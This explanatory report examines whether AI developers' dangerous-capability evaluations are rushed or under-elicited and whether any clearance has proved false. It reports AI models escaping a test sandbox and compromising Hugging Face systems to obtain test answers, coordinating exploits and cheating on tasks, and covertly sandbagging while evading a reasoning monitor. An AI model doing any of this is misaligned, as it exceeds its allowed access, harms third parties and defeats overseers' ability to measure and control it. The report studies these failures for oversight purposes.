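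Apollo and UK AISI tested Astra's behaviour and how easily people could monitor it, so their tests did not decide whether the model had crossed a capability threshold. UK AISI had enough time to find worrying behaviour but not to determine whether it had a harmless explanation, and this kind of follow-up tends to get left out when time is short. Similarly, a short capability test can be enough to raise a concern, but a short window is a much bigger problem for a developer that wants to clear a model. OpenAI needed only a few days to decide that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra.

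### Can testers make up for a short window?

Developers can reply that outside evaluators do only part of the testing. OpenAI was already evaluating Astra almost four weeks before release, while Apollo had three days. Some outside testers also get more time. Chen infers that red-teamers had access to snapshots of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch. Microsoft's red team of more than 70 experts spent several weeks on multiple checkpoints of GPT-5, although Chen points out that Microsoft isn't independent because it is OpenAI's largest investor.

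This reply is strong evidence that someone can test the model well, because a developer's staff can start before training ends, work on several checkpoints and fix faults in both the model and the tests. The reply is weaker on whether outsiders can check the result, since they can't see most of that work.

Developers can also miss faults in their own tests, even with more time. On September 22, 19 days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health benchmarks because it had misconfigured the earlier tests. Those scores had no bearing on a threshold, but OpenAI also found a fault in a cybersecurity test of GPT-5.6 Sol. The public grader it had used to test that model's ability to find software flaws could not accurately trace each flaw to its source, which artificially limited the scores. OpenAI improved the grading before it tested Astra.

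OpenAI replied to the Financial Times that automation had made testing faster. METR's experience partly supports this. Its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) announces the open-source release of Hawk, a platform for running evaluations at very large scale in the cloud. In the Codex-Max evaluation, the cheating monitor, which had caught 95% of known examples of cheating by other models, reduced the number of runs that people had to check from 385 to 27. Almost half of the 27 were false alarms, so METR still needed people to read them.

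Automation saves the most time on work that testers already know how to do. It helps less when they encounter a new kind of fault or have to design a new test. When METR tested Codex-Max, it had very few tasks that would take a person more than 20 hours and was still building more. Testers can run many attempts at the same time, but this doesn't make any single attempt faster.

A third way to make up for lost time is to ask the developer. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it sent OpenAI what it calls an assurance checklist. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credits the answers with raising METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading. METR used such a checklist again for Codex-Max and published a summary of OpenAI's assurances:

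- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities.
- It had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.
- It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.

The second assurance is particularly useful to testers with little time. An outside team is unlikely to discover in two weeks every method that the developer found in months, but it can ask the developer about them. Getting answers also takes time. METR sent its questions on November 5 and received the most important answers on November 10. It assumed the answers were true and did not verify them independently. An honest developer could also give all three assurances without looking very hard for better elicitation methods.

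METR also relied on the trend in earlier models. Codex-Max's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was a modest improvement on GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, about what METR expected. METR then estimated how far OpenAI's models might progress over the next six months. It calculated a growth rate from each of many random samples of its data, allowed for OpenAI having had similarly capable models 60 days before release, and took a result near the top of the range. This gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours.

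METR judged that agents with a time horizon below 20 hours were unlikely to make AI research more than ten times faster, or to obtain and defend the resources they would need to operate independently of people. It also expected its tests to overstate the models' abilities, because agents that could complete hour-long programming tasks still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Codex-Max was well below the 20-hour threshold. Even if METR had counted all successful cheating as real success and dropped the seven problematic tasks, the model's time horizon would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes, with a confidence interval reaching 17.4 hours. Given this margin, a few more days of work on the scaffold would probably not have changed the conclusion.

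METR had much less room for error when it relied on the trend again for GPT-5.6 Sol, because its estimates of that model's time horizon were so far apart. The trend is an imperfect substitute for testing time because it can't predict a sudden jump. It will also be too low if METR under-elicits every model by a similar proportion, and a new model that fits it may then be more capable than it looks.

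Evaluators also use a model's written reasoning to check whether it is underperforming on purpose. An AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing this. The check may be less reliable for newer models. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge and hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught less than 11% of the answers that Astra got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it would do this unprompted, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert underperformance if Astra attempted it.

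### What the number of days leaves out

Two evaluators with the same number of days can do very different amounts of work if their teams differ in size, and published testing periods seldom come with the number of people who worked on the test. Five people with three days have about as much working time as one person with three weeks, but they may get less done if each round of work has to wait for the one before.

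The amount of computing available to testers matters too. Apollo had three days with Astra and completed 10,000 ordinary runs of the simulated research task and 20,000 control runs, because OpenAI gave it high-throughput access for two of those days. An evaluator with a low limit on requests might not manage that in a month. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens. How much METR can run on an unreleased model therefore depends partly on the developer.

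Access can also be incomplete. UK AISI reported that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing on long simulated hacking runs. METR had a version of Codex-Max that showed the model's reasoning, but no guarantee that OpenAI would not retain the data, which can concern evaluators who want to keep their tasks secret. METR examined the reasoning in only 81 transcripts and hoped to cover all its main tests in future. The API also could not generate several responses at once, so METR's scaffold used more tokens for each action. METR therefore raised the limit to 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had ever allowed.

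Good access doesn't guarantee a clear result, either. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its coding scaffold, but cheating still prevented a robust measurement. METR also thinks some questions can't be answered by any test of this kind. It says evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to find out whether a model has learned to evade the developer's monitoring.

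Reporting takes up part of the window. OpenAI had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5, Codex-Max and Sol before publication. METR shared preliminary results for GPT-5 on August 1, 2025, six days before the release, so it had 22 days from receiving the first checkpoint to produce results OpenAI could act on.

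## Have developers under-elicited in tests that decided a threshold?

Developers have used weak elicitation in some of the tests they relied on to clear models, and Anthropic has admitted doing so. It is harder to show that better elicitation would have reversed a decision, because developers usually combine several tests and seldom publish enough for outsiders to redo the calculation.

### Stein-Perlman's critique

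Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety. In 2025 he read each major company's latest report on dangerous capabilities and published his objections, starting with *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025). As far as he knew, almost nobody else was doing this.

He complained that companies under-elicited their models and that they published strong scores without explaining why those scores showed a model was safe. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or beat human experts on most of the company's biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded that it was only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, and did not say what result would have changed its mind. The two problems make each other worse, because if a company doesn't state the score that would worry it, nobody can work out how large an elicitation gap would have to be to matter.

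Stein-Perlman called his examples cherry-picked and said the companies disclosed too little for a systematic comparison. His examples can therefore show that weak elicitation happened but not how common it was.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro said almost nothing about elicitation, except that DeepMind barred the model from the internet for security reasons. The model solved four of the twelve hardest challenges in a new hacking test. This set off DeepMind's early warning, but DeepMind did not consider it enough to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. Stein-Perlman had heard that DeepMind allowed at least ten attempts per challenge, but the report did not mention it. Four successes would be much more worrying if the model had only one attempt at each challenge than if it had ten.

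He was harsher about Meta, which had tested language models on hacking tasks without letting them reason step by step or use tools. Meta concluded from the low scores that such models were unlikely to disrupt cybersecurity. Other researchers then allowed both and raised the score on one of the tests from 5% to 100%. This appears to be the GPT-4 Turbo result that Barnett and Thiergart cite. Meta left the same techniques out of its next version of the test and listed their absence as a limitation.

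### The RE-Bench comparison

Stein-Perlman's best-known example concerns RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills. It has seven machine-learning engineering tasks, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page. In each, the agent gets a working solution and tries to improve it. In February 2025, Anthropic ran modified versions of four of the tasks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One is to write a faster routine for a graphics chip, and another is to repair a damaged language model. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than the solution it started with, and 1 means it matched a human expert's. Scores can go well above 1.

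Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.2386, which Anthropic described as a very mild improvement on the previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), and within the noise. By Stein-Perlman's figures, the previous model scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests, but METR had earlier got 0.51 from it on the same four tasks. If the scores are comparable, switching from Anthropic's methods to METR's raised the score by about ten times as much as switching from the old model to the new one.

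Anthropic's scores may well not be comparable with METR's. Anthropic warned in its report that differences in infrastructure prevented a direct comparison. Stein-Perlman called this "obfuscation" and thought Anthropic should have said how much of the gap came from its own weaker elicitation. But he also wrote that METR's way of reporting results seemed complicated and that he had not investigated it. Anthropic's samples were also small, with only four runs on one of the tasks.

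The scoring rule alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose a model scores 0.51 in a quarter of its runs and 0.11 in the rest. Its average is 0.21. If a tester instead takes the best of ten runs, the expected score is about 0.49, with the same model, scaffold and tasks. METR's own data also give very different figures for this model under different rules. When Stanford AIMS Lab counted METR's runs on all seven tasks simply as successes or failures, Sonnet 3.6 succeeded in 9%. (Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 97%, so the test can no longer rule out much.)

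The comparison is therefore good evidence that Anthropic owed readers an explanation, but only weak evidence of how much capability it missed. Anthropic also set no pass mark for the RE-Bench score, so the score did not decide anything by itself.

### The tests that cleared Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Two other tests did have pass marks. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, or otherwise speed up AI development dramatically. It considered both ruled out if the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

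The main evidence came from 42 of the harder problems in SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic ran them 20 times, and the model solved an average of 9.65, or 23%, against a pass mark of 50%. This score averages single attempts, whereas Anthropic had previously planned to count a task as passed if the model solved it at least once in ten tries. Anthropic had reasoned, in a passage Stein-Perlman quotes and agrees with, that a model with a 10% success rate on a task can probably be improved to a much higher rate without much difficulty.

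Under that earlier rule, the result could have been anywhere from 23%, if the model always solved the same problems and never the others, to about 93%, if it had the same chance of solving every problem. Anthropic ran each problem 20 times, so it could have calculated the figure, but it reported only the average.

There is a reasonable case for using the average, because Anthropic's threshold was about tasks the model could do reliably, and a model that succeeds once in ten tries isn't reliable. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed with him about this. But the case is weaker if the aim is to measure what the model could do with a little more work on prompts and tools, which Anthropic originally wanted its rule to cover.

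The model came much closer to passing the other test. It had to write an efficient program to remove near-duplicate entries from a file, and Anthropic counted a trial as a success if the result scored above 80% on a standard measure of accuracy. The pass mark was success in 20% of trials. The model succeeded in 4 of 30 (13%), two short of the mark. Even without any elicitation gap, a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would get four or fewer successes in 30 trials about a quarter of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the result was close. A pass here would probably not have changed the decision, because the model was still far below the mark on SWE-bench and success on one task would not show ability across a wide range of tasks.

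Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of the same model contain a stronger hint of hidden capability. The model failed all 30 attempts at each of four challenges that involved breaking into several connected machines. But with a specialised scaffold called Incalmo, which handles the low-level details of an attack, it extracted all the target data from two of three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, with five attempts at each. The tasks also differed, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gap. Anthropic did not treat the successes as a sign of immediate danger, because Incalmo did not yet work outside these scenarios.

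Weak elicitation at this stage could also have prevented further testing. Anthropic planned to run its hardest hacking challenges only if the model did well on the medium ones, which included the network challenges, or if experts judged the model a significant advance for unsophisticated attackers. It skipped the hardest challenges because the model had not succeeded widely on the medium ones. In the simulated networks, the model tended to stop after extracting only part of the data, a kind of failure that better prompting can often fix.

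The same report describes more careful testing in biology. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of the model where it had one, and kept the best of several answers. It also decided that a set of laboratory questions had become too easy to rule anything out, although it had tested the model on them without search or biology software. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic's next report again cited results on these questions as below the threshold, without mentioning that Anthropic had called them invalid for this purpose.

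### One attempt or several

Stein-Perlman's clearest example of the effect of counting attempts came from Google DeepMind. The company first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skills, then recalculated the same model's score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. If the score were a simple success rate and the attempts were independent, eight attempts would be enough to produce this rise.

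The higher figure is probably closer to what a research team could get, because researchers can usually run an experiment several times and keep the best result. This does not mean the model had crossed DeepMind's threshold, since a threshold written for single attempts would have to be higher if testers allowed eight. But a reader who saw only the 0.15 figure would have had a very misleading impression of how often the model could do the work.

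He also criticised OpenAI for allowing only one attempt on AI research tasks, although its January 2025 report on o3-mini had given results with ten attempts at machine-learning competitions. By July 2026 OpenAI was using a revised version of the competition test, which lets the agent make up to three submissions and see its score after each. This is closer to how a researcher works, but it still allows far fewer tries than a company could make.

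### What Anthropic admitted in October 2024

Anthropic had already found weak elicitation in its own tests before Stein-Perlman wrote. Its safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and after the policy's first year the company reviewed how well it had followed it. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) lists several failures to meet "the full letter of its requirements":

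- Anthropic completed one set of evaluations three days late.
- It had not been clear about how and where to record changes to the provisional tests named in the policy.
- In some evaluations, it might have got slightly better performance by using standard techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.

Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. It used the three extra days to improve the evaluations, so the delay probably made the results more reliable. The missing techniques matter more, because both were well known at the time. Davidson and colleagues had estimated the year before that each could improve results on some tests as much as a many-fold increase in training compute.

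Anthropic's defence was that its models were still far enough from the thresholds. This could easily be right, since underestimating a score by a few points doesn't matter if the margin is 40 points. But Anthropic estimated that margin with the same tests it had under-elicited, and the announcement doesn't name the tests or give the scores. "Slightly" is also Anthropic's own estimate, since the only way to know how much the techniques would have added was to rerun the tests with them.

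Anthropic concluded from the review that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better. It could also have concluded that it should rerun the affected tests and publish both scores. Even so, few developers have volunteered this kind of information about their own tests, and outside critics would have found it very hard to discover.

### Refusals and the 90% score

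Refusals are also a form of weak elicitation, and how testers count them can determine whether a model reaches a threshold. On the 60-question laboratory-knowledge test described earlier, the threshold was 80%, or 48 correct answers. GPT-6 Astra answered 38 questions correctly (63.33%), but its score rose to 54 (90.00%) when OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct. Astra must therefore have refused or evaded 16 questions and got 6 wrong.

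| Treatment of the 16 declined questions | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 38 of 60 | 63.3% |
| Answered by guessing among four choices | 42 of 60 | 70.0% |
| Left out | 38 of 44 | 86.4% |
| Counted as correct | 54 of 60 | 90.0% |

Astra would have needed to get 10 of the 16 declined questions right to reach the threshold. It got 86% of the questions it answered right, so it seems likely to have managed this if the declined questions were about as difficult as the others. But a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will decline the questions that look most dangerous, and these could be easier or harder than average.

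The 90% figure probably overstates Astra's capability, because it assumes that the model would have got every declined question right. Under this method, a model's adjusted score rises if it starts refusing questions it would have got wrong, and a model that refused everything would score 100%. Astra did refuse more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributed most of the large jumps in its reported scores to safety training rather than to greater capability.

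SecureBio leaves refusals out when calculating scores. This avoids giving the model credit for answers it never gave, but the score can mislead if the model refuses mostly hard questions or mostly easy ones. Testers can avoid this problem by asking a helpful-only version the same questions. OpenAI reported helpful-only results for most of its biology tests for the Critical threshold, but left refusals out of the scores for the High threshold.

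Astra also failed another of the High-level tests, on fixing errors in published laboratory procedures. Refusals can't explain that failure, because adjusting for them raised the score only from 41.4% to 45.4%, still below the 54% threshold. Better elicitation might have improved the answers Astra did give and raised the score further.

OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology, so this test did not contribute to a false clearance. If the 90% is too high, OpenAI may have applied safeguards the model did not need. OpenAI said that laboratory studies with human participants might eventually change its conclusion. When a developer can't tell which of several scores is right, using the highest one is safer if the alternative is to release a dangerous model without safeguards.

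One of Astra's biology scores for the Critical threshold looks more like an elicitation problem. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Only one candidate in each set was correct, but OpenAI deliberately did not tell the models how many were. A random guesser who knew to pick one would have scored about 20%. Astra's zero therefore probably reflects how it handled that uncertainty more than what it knew about proteins. OpenAI retired the test and based its decision on four others.

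### The developers' case

Developers can reply that they now put a lot of work into elicitation. Before ruling out Critical hacking ability in GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI ran campaigns lasting several days in which the model searched for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, pursuing many lines of investigation at once. People supervised and redirected the campaigns, and separate checks confirmed whether a crash was a real security flaw. Sol found credible leads and gained partial control in some cases, but never produced a complete working attack. Results from this kind of testing are much better evidence for clearing a model than a low score on a set of puzzles.

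OpenAI has also begun to publish more about how scores depend on effort. Its GPT-5.6 report plots scores across reasoning levels instead of giving single figures, and it reports results for one hacking test under both two-hour and six-hour limits. For Astra, OpenAI removed the time limit on that test and capped only the number of tokens. Anthropic said it read failed runs and rewrote its prompts to address the failures, gave the model tools and external memory, and tested both standard and helpful-only versions for hacking ability.

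An outsider still can't judge from most of these descriptions whether the effort was enough. OpenAI says it tested "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", but doesn't say how much each method added or when it stopped looking for improvements.

Precautionary classification is the developers' strongest argument because it makes the size of the elicitation gap less important. In 2026 OpenAI used this approach for biology and, in August, for Astra's hacking ability, but not for AI self-improvement.

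### Can a lower bound support "not reached"?

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra below High in AI self-improvement, although both reports described the test results as a lower bound. To support these ratings, OpenAI needs a further reason to think that the elicitation gap is smaller than the margin between its results and the High threshold.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in this category if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI tests for this with five sets of tasks: fixing bugs in its research experiments, speeding up code for its own chips, training a small language model faster, improving an existing model, and entering machine-learning competitions. It introduced this group of tests with GPT-5.6 because models were scoring close to the maximum on one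 of the old tests, and another contained problems that were impossible to solve under the test conditions.

The argument for clearance is that a model that does badly on tasks like these couldn't do the work of a research engineer. Anthropic used the same reasoning for its AI research tests in 2025. Like Barnett and Thiergart's argument from a simpler step, it depends on good elicitation and weakens as models improve and fail fewer tasks.

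Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, fixing 32 of the 41 bugs and failing on only nine. Some of the bugs had taken experienced researchers days to fix. OpenAI did not give the indicative threshold in its discussion of the result. Each bug is worth 2.4 percentage points, so Astra would have needed three more fixes to reach a threshold of 85%, or five more to reach 90%.

On the other tests, OpenAI described Astra as strong at speeding up chip code and better than Sol at training a small model. It pointed out that training a small model on one chip doesn't show the ability to run the huge training projects behind frontier models. That's true, and it means a high score wouldn't prove that Astra is High, but it isn't evidence that Astra is below High.

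Some of the test conditions probably also lowered the scores. In the test of improving an existing model, OpenAI gave agents one graphics chip and five hours, half the time allowed in the full version. More effort doesn't always help here, because OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 and earlier models sometimes did worse at higher reasoning settings by focusing too narrowly on the test. But it would be hard to know in advance that Astra wouldn't benefit from the other five hours.

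The competition test gives a more direct reason for doubt. To set the scale, OpenAI produced strong solutions with software that uses extra computing power on each problem. It then ranked solutions that models produced without that software against the strong ones. So OpenAI has a better elicitation method than the one it used to produce the scores. This matters for the self-improvement threshold because that threshold is about what OpenAI's own researchers can get from the model, and they are the people most likely to have the software. It would matter less for a threshold about novices, who may not have it.

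A clearance also depends on the model trying its best. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform covertly on an internal software-engineering test, a monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught none of the cases. This was even worse than the monitoring result on the hazardous-knowledge test described earlier. Sol did not underperform on the software test even when OpenAI told it to.

None of this shows that Astra was High. OpenAI may have had a comfortable margin on several tests, and its Safety Advisory Group may have seen evidence that the company did not publish. OpenAI could also have looked directly at Astra's effect on its researchers, since it defines the threshold by that effect. It has plenty of data on how its staff use its models, and it used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to compare how often Astra and Sol misbehaved. But it restricted Astra's internal use at first, so it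 may have had less experience with this model than with earlier ones.

Asking researchers how much a model helps them is a poor substitute for testing the model. Anthropic used survey evidence in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models did not pose a serious risk from automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) questions this evidence, citing METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated survey answers. METR also thought that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A developer would learn more by measuring how much work its researchers complete with and without the model.

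## Has any clearance been shown to be false?

None of the best-known cases proves that a clearance was false. In several, the testing was plainly too weak, and in one, OpenAI's models did something more alarming than anything in their published tests. But a weak test can still produce the right result, so proving a clearance false requires separate evidence about the model.

### What would count as proof

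The strongest evidence of a false clearance would be a retest in which the release version of a cleared model, with better elicitation, crosses the same threshold. This could happen even if no one was careless, because the scaffold that raised the score might not have existed when the developer made its decision.

If the developer withdrew the clearance, that would be nearly as convincing, because the developer has private results and little wish to admit a mistake. However, it might do so only because it is no longer sure, rather than because it has found that the model has the capability. It is weaker evidence still if people use a released model to do something its developer said it couldn't do, because outsiders seldom know how much of the work the people did, or whether the task was hard enough to meet the wording of the threshold.

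When a stronger successor crosses a threshold, that doesn't prove the older model was wrongly cleared. OpenAI cleared o3 of High capability in biology in April 2025. Four months later, it treated the newer model as High, according to the *GPT-5* system card. Further training could explain the change. OpenAI also said it had no "definitive evidence" that even GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

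A retest can also refute a developer's argument without showing that its conclusion is false. Other researchers got far higher scores than Meta on one of its hacking tests, and Stein-Perlman (2025) later called Meta's reasoning "totally wrong" in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He also said that the model didn't have dangerous hacking abilities, but he gave no evidence for this.

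### o1 and Claude Sonnet 4

Critics of o1's clearance cite no retest of the release version. METR and the American and British institutes had earlier checkpoints, as OpenAI did, and none of their results changed a risk level. The dispute is therefore good evidence that the procedure was bad, but it doesn't establish whether the rating was wrong.

The case that Claude Sonnet 4 was wrongly cleared rests on a single comment. In 2025 Anthropic decided that its larger model, Claude Opus 4, needed stricter protections because it might have dangerous biological capabilities, but that Sonnet 4 did not need them. It also said it had ruled out dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic kept pointing out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe. A user called sanxiyn commented on his post that the cybersecurity results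 were under-elicited, and that testers who couldn't get Sonnet 4 to find previously unknown software flaws lacked skill. The user said the model could find such flaws, and that sanxiyn and others were reporting some.

This is plausible, but the comment doesn't name the software, how serious the flaws were, or how much guidance the model needed. Finding a flaw is also only one step in an attack, and Anthropic's main indicators were attacks on whole simulated networks. The comment would matter more for Anthropic's second argument, that models without the skills for a certain kind of exploitation challenge are unlikely to help experts meaningfully. If Sonnet 4 did badly on those challenges and still helped a skilled team find real flaws, that argument fails. Even then, the model might not have crossed a threshold, and the comment has no bearing on the biology decision.

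### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious candidate for a false clearance is an incident that OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21, 2026. During an internal hacking test, its models broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face's production systems to get the answers to the test. The models had worked out on their own that Hugging Face might have the answers. OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the filters it uses in its products to measure their maximum ability.

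In its first statement, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it described the second model as a research prototype it had never intended to release, and said it had deactivated and encrypted the model. By September, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI was attributing the intrusion primarily to the internal model. OpenAI said in its August 7 announcement that Astra took no part.

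Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted several critics who thought the models had reached Critical. OpenAI did not answer her specific questions about this. A model can reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- It develops working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, without human help.
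- It devises and carries out a novel attack strategy against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

One incident could hardly establish the first condition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading put the models at Critical, but he acknowledged that the phrase about severity left room for dispute. The incident fits the second condition much better. OpenAI wrote that it showed advanced models can find and exploit "novel attack paths in real-world systems". It is still unclear whether the systems the models attacked count as hardened, and how much each model contributed.

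On July 9 OpenAI had rated Sol High but not Critical, and said that in testing it could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. UK AISI had already seen Sol finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, and judged that it could attack at least small networks with weak defences. So the incident would contradict the rating only if the defences were strong and Sol could have beaten them without the prototype.

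A later test suggests that it probably couldn't have. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra 22 challenges based on the kinds of software found in its internal systems, such as components that control what a program can reach. Sol broke one and Astra ten. The result fits OpenAI's account that the stronger model did most of the work, but the test did not recreate the incident, and Sol might have done better with as much computing power as the models used in July.

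Neither the July statement nor the two August announcements give the prototype a rating. Without a decision that it was below Critical, there is no clearance to prove false. OpenAI may instead have failed to classify a dangerous model in time, which could be just as harmful. If the prototype was Critical, OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans", even though OpenAI never meant to release it. Deactivating the prototype did stop work on it, but OpenAI didn't present this as the halt it had promised in its framework for Critical models.

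### Did OpenAI revise a decision?

OpenAI didn't raise Sol's rating before it rated Astra Critical. On August 7 it repeated that it had assessed Sol as High. On August 18 it described the incident and the evidence about Astra as separate developments. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models "of Sol capability or higher", so it was treating Sol-level models as more dangerous than before. In September OpenAI called Astra its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, which implies that it hadn't given Sol or the prototype that rating.

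The same system card describes the closest thing to a retest of Sol. Irregular, which had tested Sol in July, ran it again as a comparison for Astra.

| Irregular's tests of Sol | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real products: challenges solved | 19 of 197 (9.6%) | 34 of 226 (15.0%) |
| Real products: hardest category | 0 of 9 | 0 of 7 |
| Long simulated attacks: solved at least once | 7 of 11 | 6 of 10 |
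| Long simulated attacks: average success | 28% | about 27% |

The apparent improvement in the first row may reflect a change in the set of challenges. Even if the two sets were equally hard, chance would produce a difference this large roughly one time in ten. The results in the other rows barely changed. These results don't suggest that Irregular had missed a large amount of capability in July.

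It also doesn't settle whether Sol was Critical, because OpenAI used different tests for that decision. OpenAI cleared Sol partly with VulnLMP, its test on widely used software, but retired that test before rating Astra. For Astra, it relied instead on other benchmarks and on attempts to break into a hardened browser and an operating system. OpenAI gives no result for Sol in its account of those attempts. Sol might well have failed to break in, since it did much worse than Astra on most of the shared tests, but trying it on the same targets would have been the most informative retest available.

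In February 2026 safety experts accused OpenAI of skipping required protections against misbehaviour by GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High in cybersecurity. According to Nolan, OpenAI answered that its framework required these protections only if the model could also work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. After the Hugging Face incident, Johnson said that the models involved clearly had it. He was right to ask whether OpenAI had the protections in place by then. But those models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the incident can't show that OpenAI had been wrong about the older model.

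No developer in these cases reversed a "not crossed" decision on the same model. When Anthropic admitted to weak elicitation in 2024, it did not announce that any model had crossed a threshold after all.

### Why proof is rare

Developers have little reason to keep testing a model once they have a better one. When they do retest the old model, it is usually as a baseline for the new one, and they may use a different version. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. Developers also replace tests that have become too easy, which leaves the older scores with nothing to compare them to.

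The wording of thresholds makes it hard to agree on what a retest would have to show. Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro in biology because the model did not "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key stages of making a weapon. Stein-Perlman noted that DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison or any statement of what would change its conclusion. Even if a critic's retest doubled every score, DeepMind could still say that the help was inconsistent. The wording can also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. A retest against new definitions wouldn't show whether a model had met the old ones.

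Outsiders seldom get the version of a model they would need to check a clearance. Helpful-only versions stay with the developer and a few chosen evaluators, so anyone else has to test a model that refuses. Product safeguards are a further barrier. OpenAI reports that its safeguards for Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful cybersecurity activity as those for earlier models, so an independent researcher who fails to get an attack out of Sol can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguards stopped it. OpenAI offers some security professionals models with fewer safeguards, and if one of these professionals succeeded, that would be useful evidence.

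Even a success may stay partly secret, because researchers who find a serious flaw normally give the software's maintainers time to fix it before publishing details. This may be why sanxiyn gave none. In biology, hardly anyone would want proof from use after release, because it could mean that someone had built a weapon. A laboratory study with volunteers is safer, but it takes so long that a newer model may be out before the results arrive.

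The lack of a proven case is weak evidence of how many clearances are false. Suppose, for illustration, that 4 of 20 clearances are false and each false one has a 5% chance of being publicly exposed. The chance that none of the four is exposed is then 81%. If outsiders retested old models often enough to raise each false clearance's chance of exposure to 50%, that figure would fall to about 6%, and the lack of a proven case would be reassuring.

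### Haste, cost or intent?

The lack of proof also makes motive hard to judge. A company in a hurry will test whichever checkpoint is ready, stop early and reuse an old scaffold, all of which produce low scores. A company trying to save money will do much the same, and so will one that would rather not find a dangerous capability before its competitor's next release.

There is some direct evidence that testing was rushed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report from September 29. According to the report, two OpenAI employees warned top executives that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The newspaper had seen messages in which the employees raised their concerns,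 which makes this stronger evidence than a recollection. But the employees were worried about security during the tests, and the passage doesn't say that anyone wanted a lower score.

CSIS cites a timeline of the incident that is consistent with this. Weeks before the attack, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI noticed after this caused an outage, patched the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days, the models had rebuilt their communication channel. A company trying to hide its models' abilities might have responded as OpenAI did, but so might one that treated the episode as an engineering fault and wanted to resume training.

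The evidence about OpenAI's staffing is weaker still. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

The cost of computing probably explains less than it seems to. Even UK AISI's longest hacking runs cost very little by a frontier developer's standards. Skilled staff and days before a launch are much scarcer, so in practice cost is hard to separate from haste as an explanation.

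Some of the evidence counts against deliberate suppression. The early checkpoint of o1 made OpenAI's new flagship look no better than its trial version, which would be an odd result for a company to arrange on purpose. In August 2026, OpenAI also reached a conclusion about Astra from its own tests that led to stricter security requirements. OpenAI says these requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers. But OpenAI made that decision weeks after a public security failure, while under wide public scrutiny, so it is limited evidence of how the company behaves without such scrutiny.

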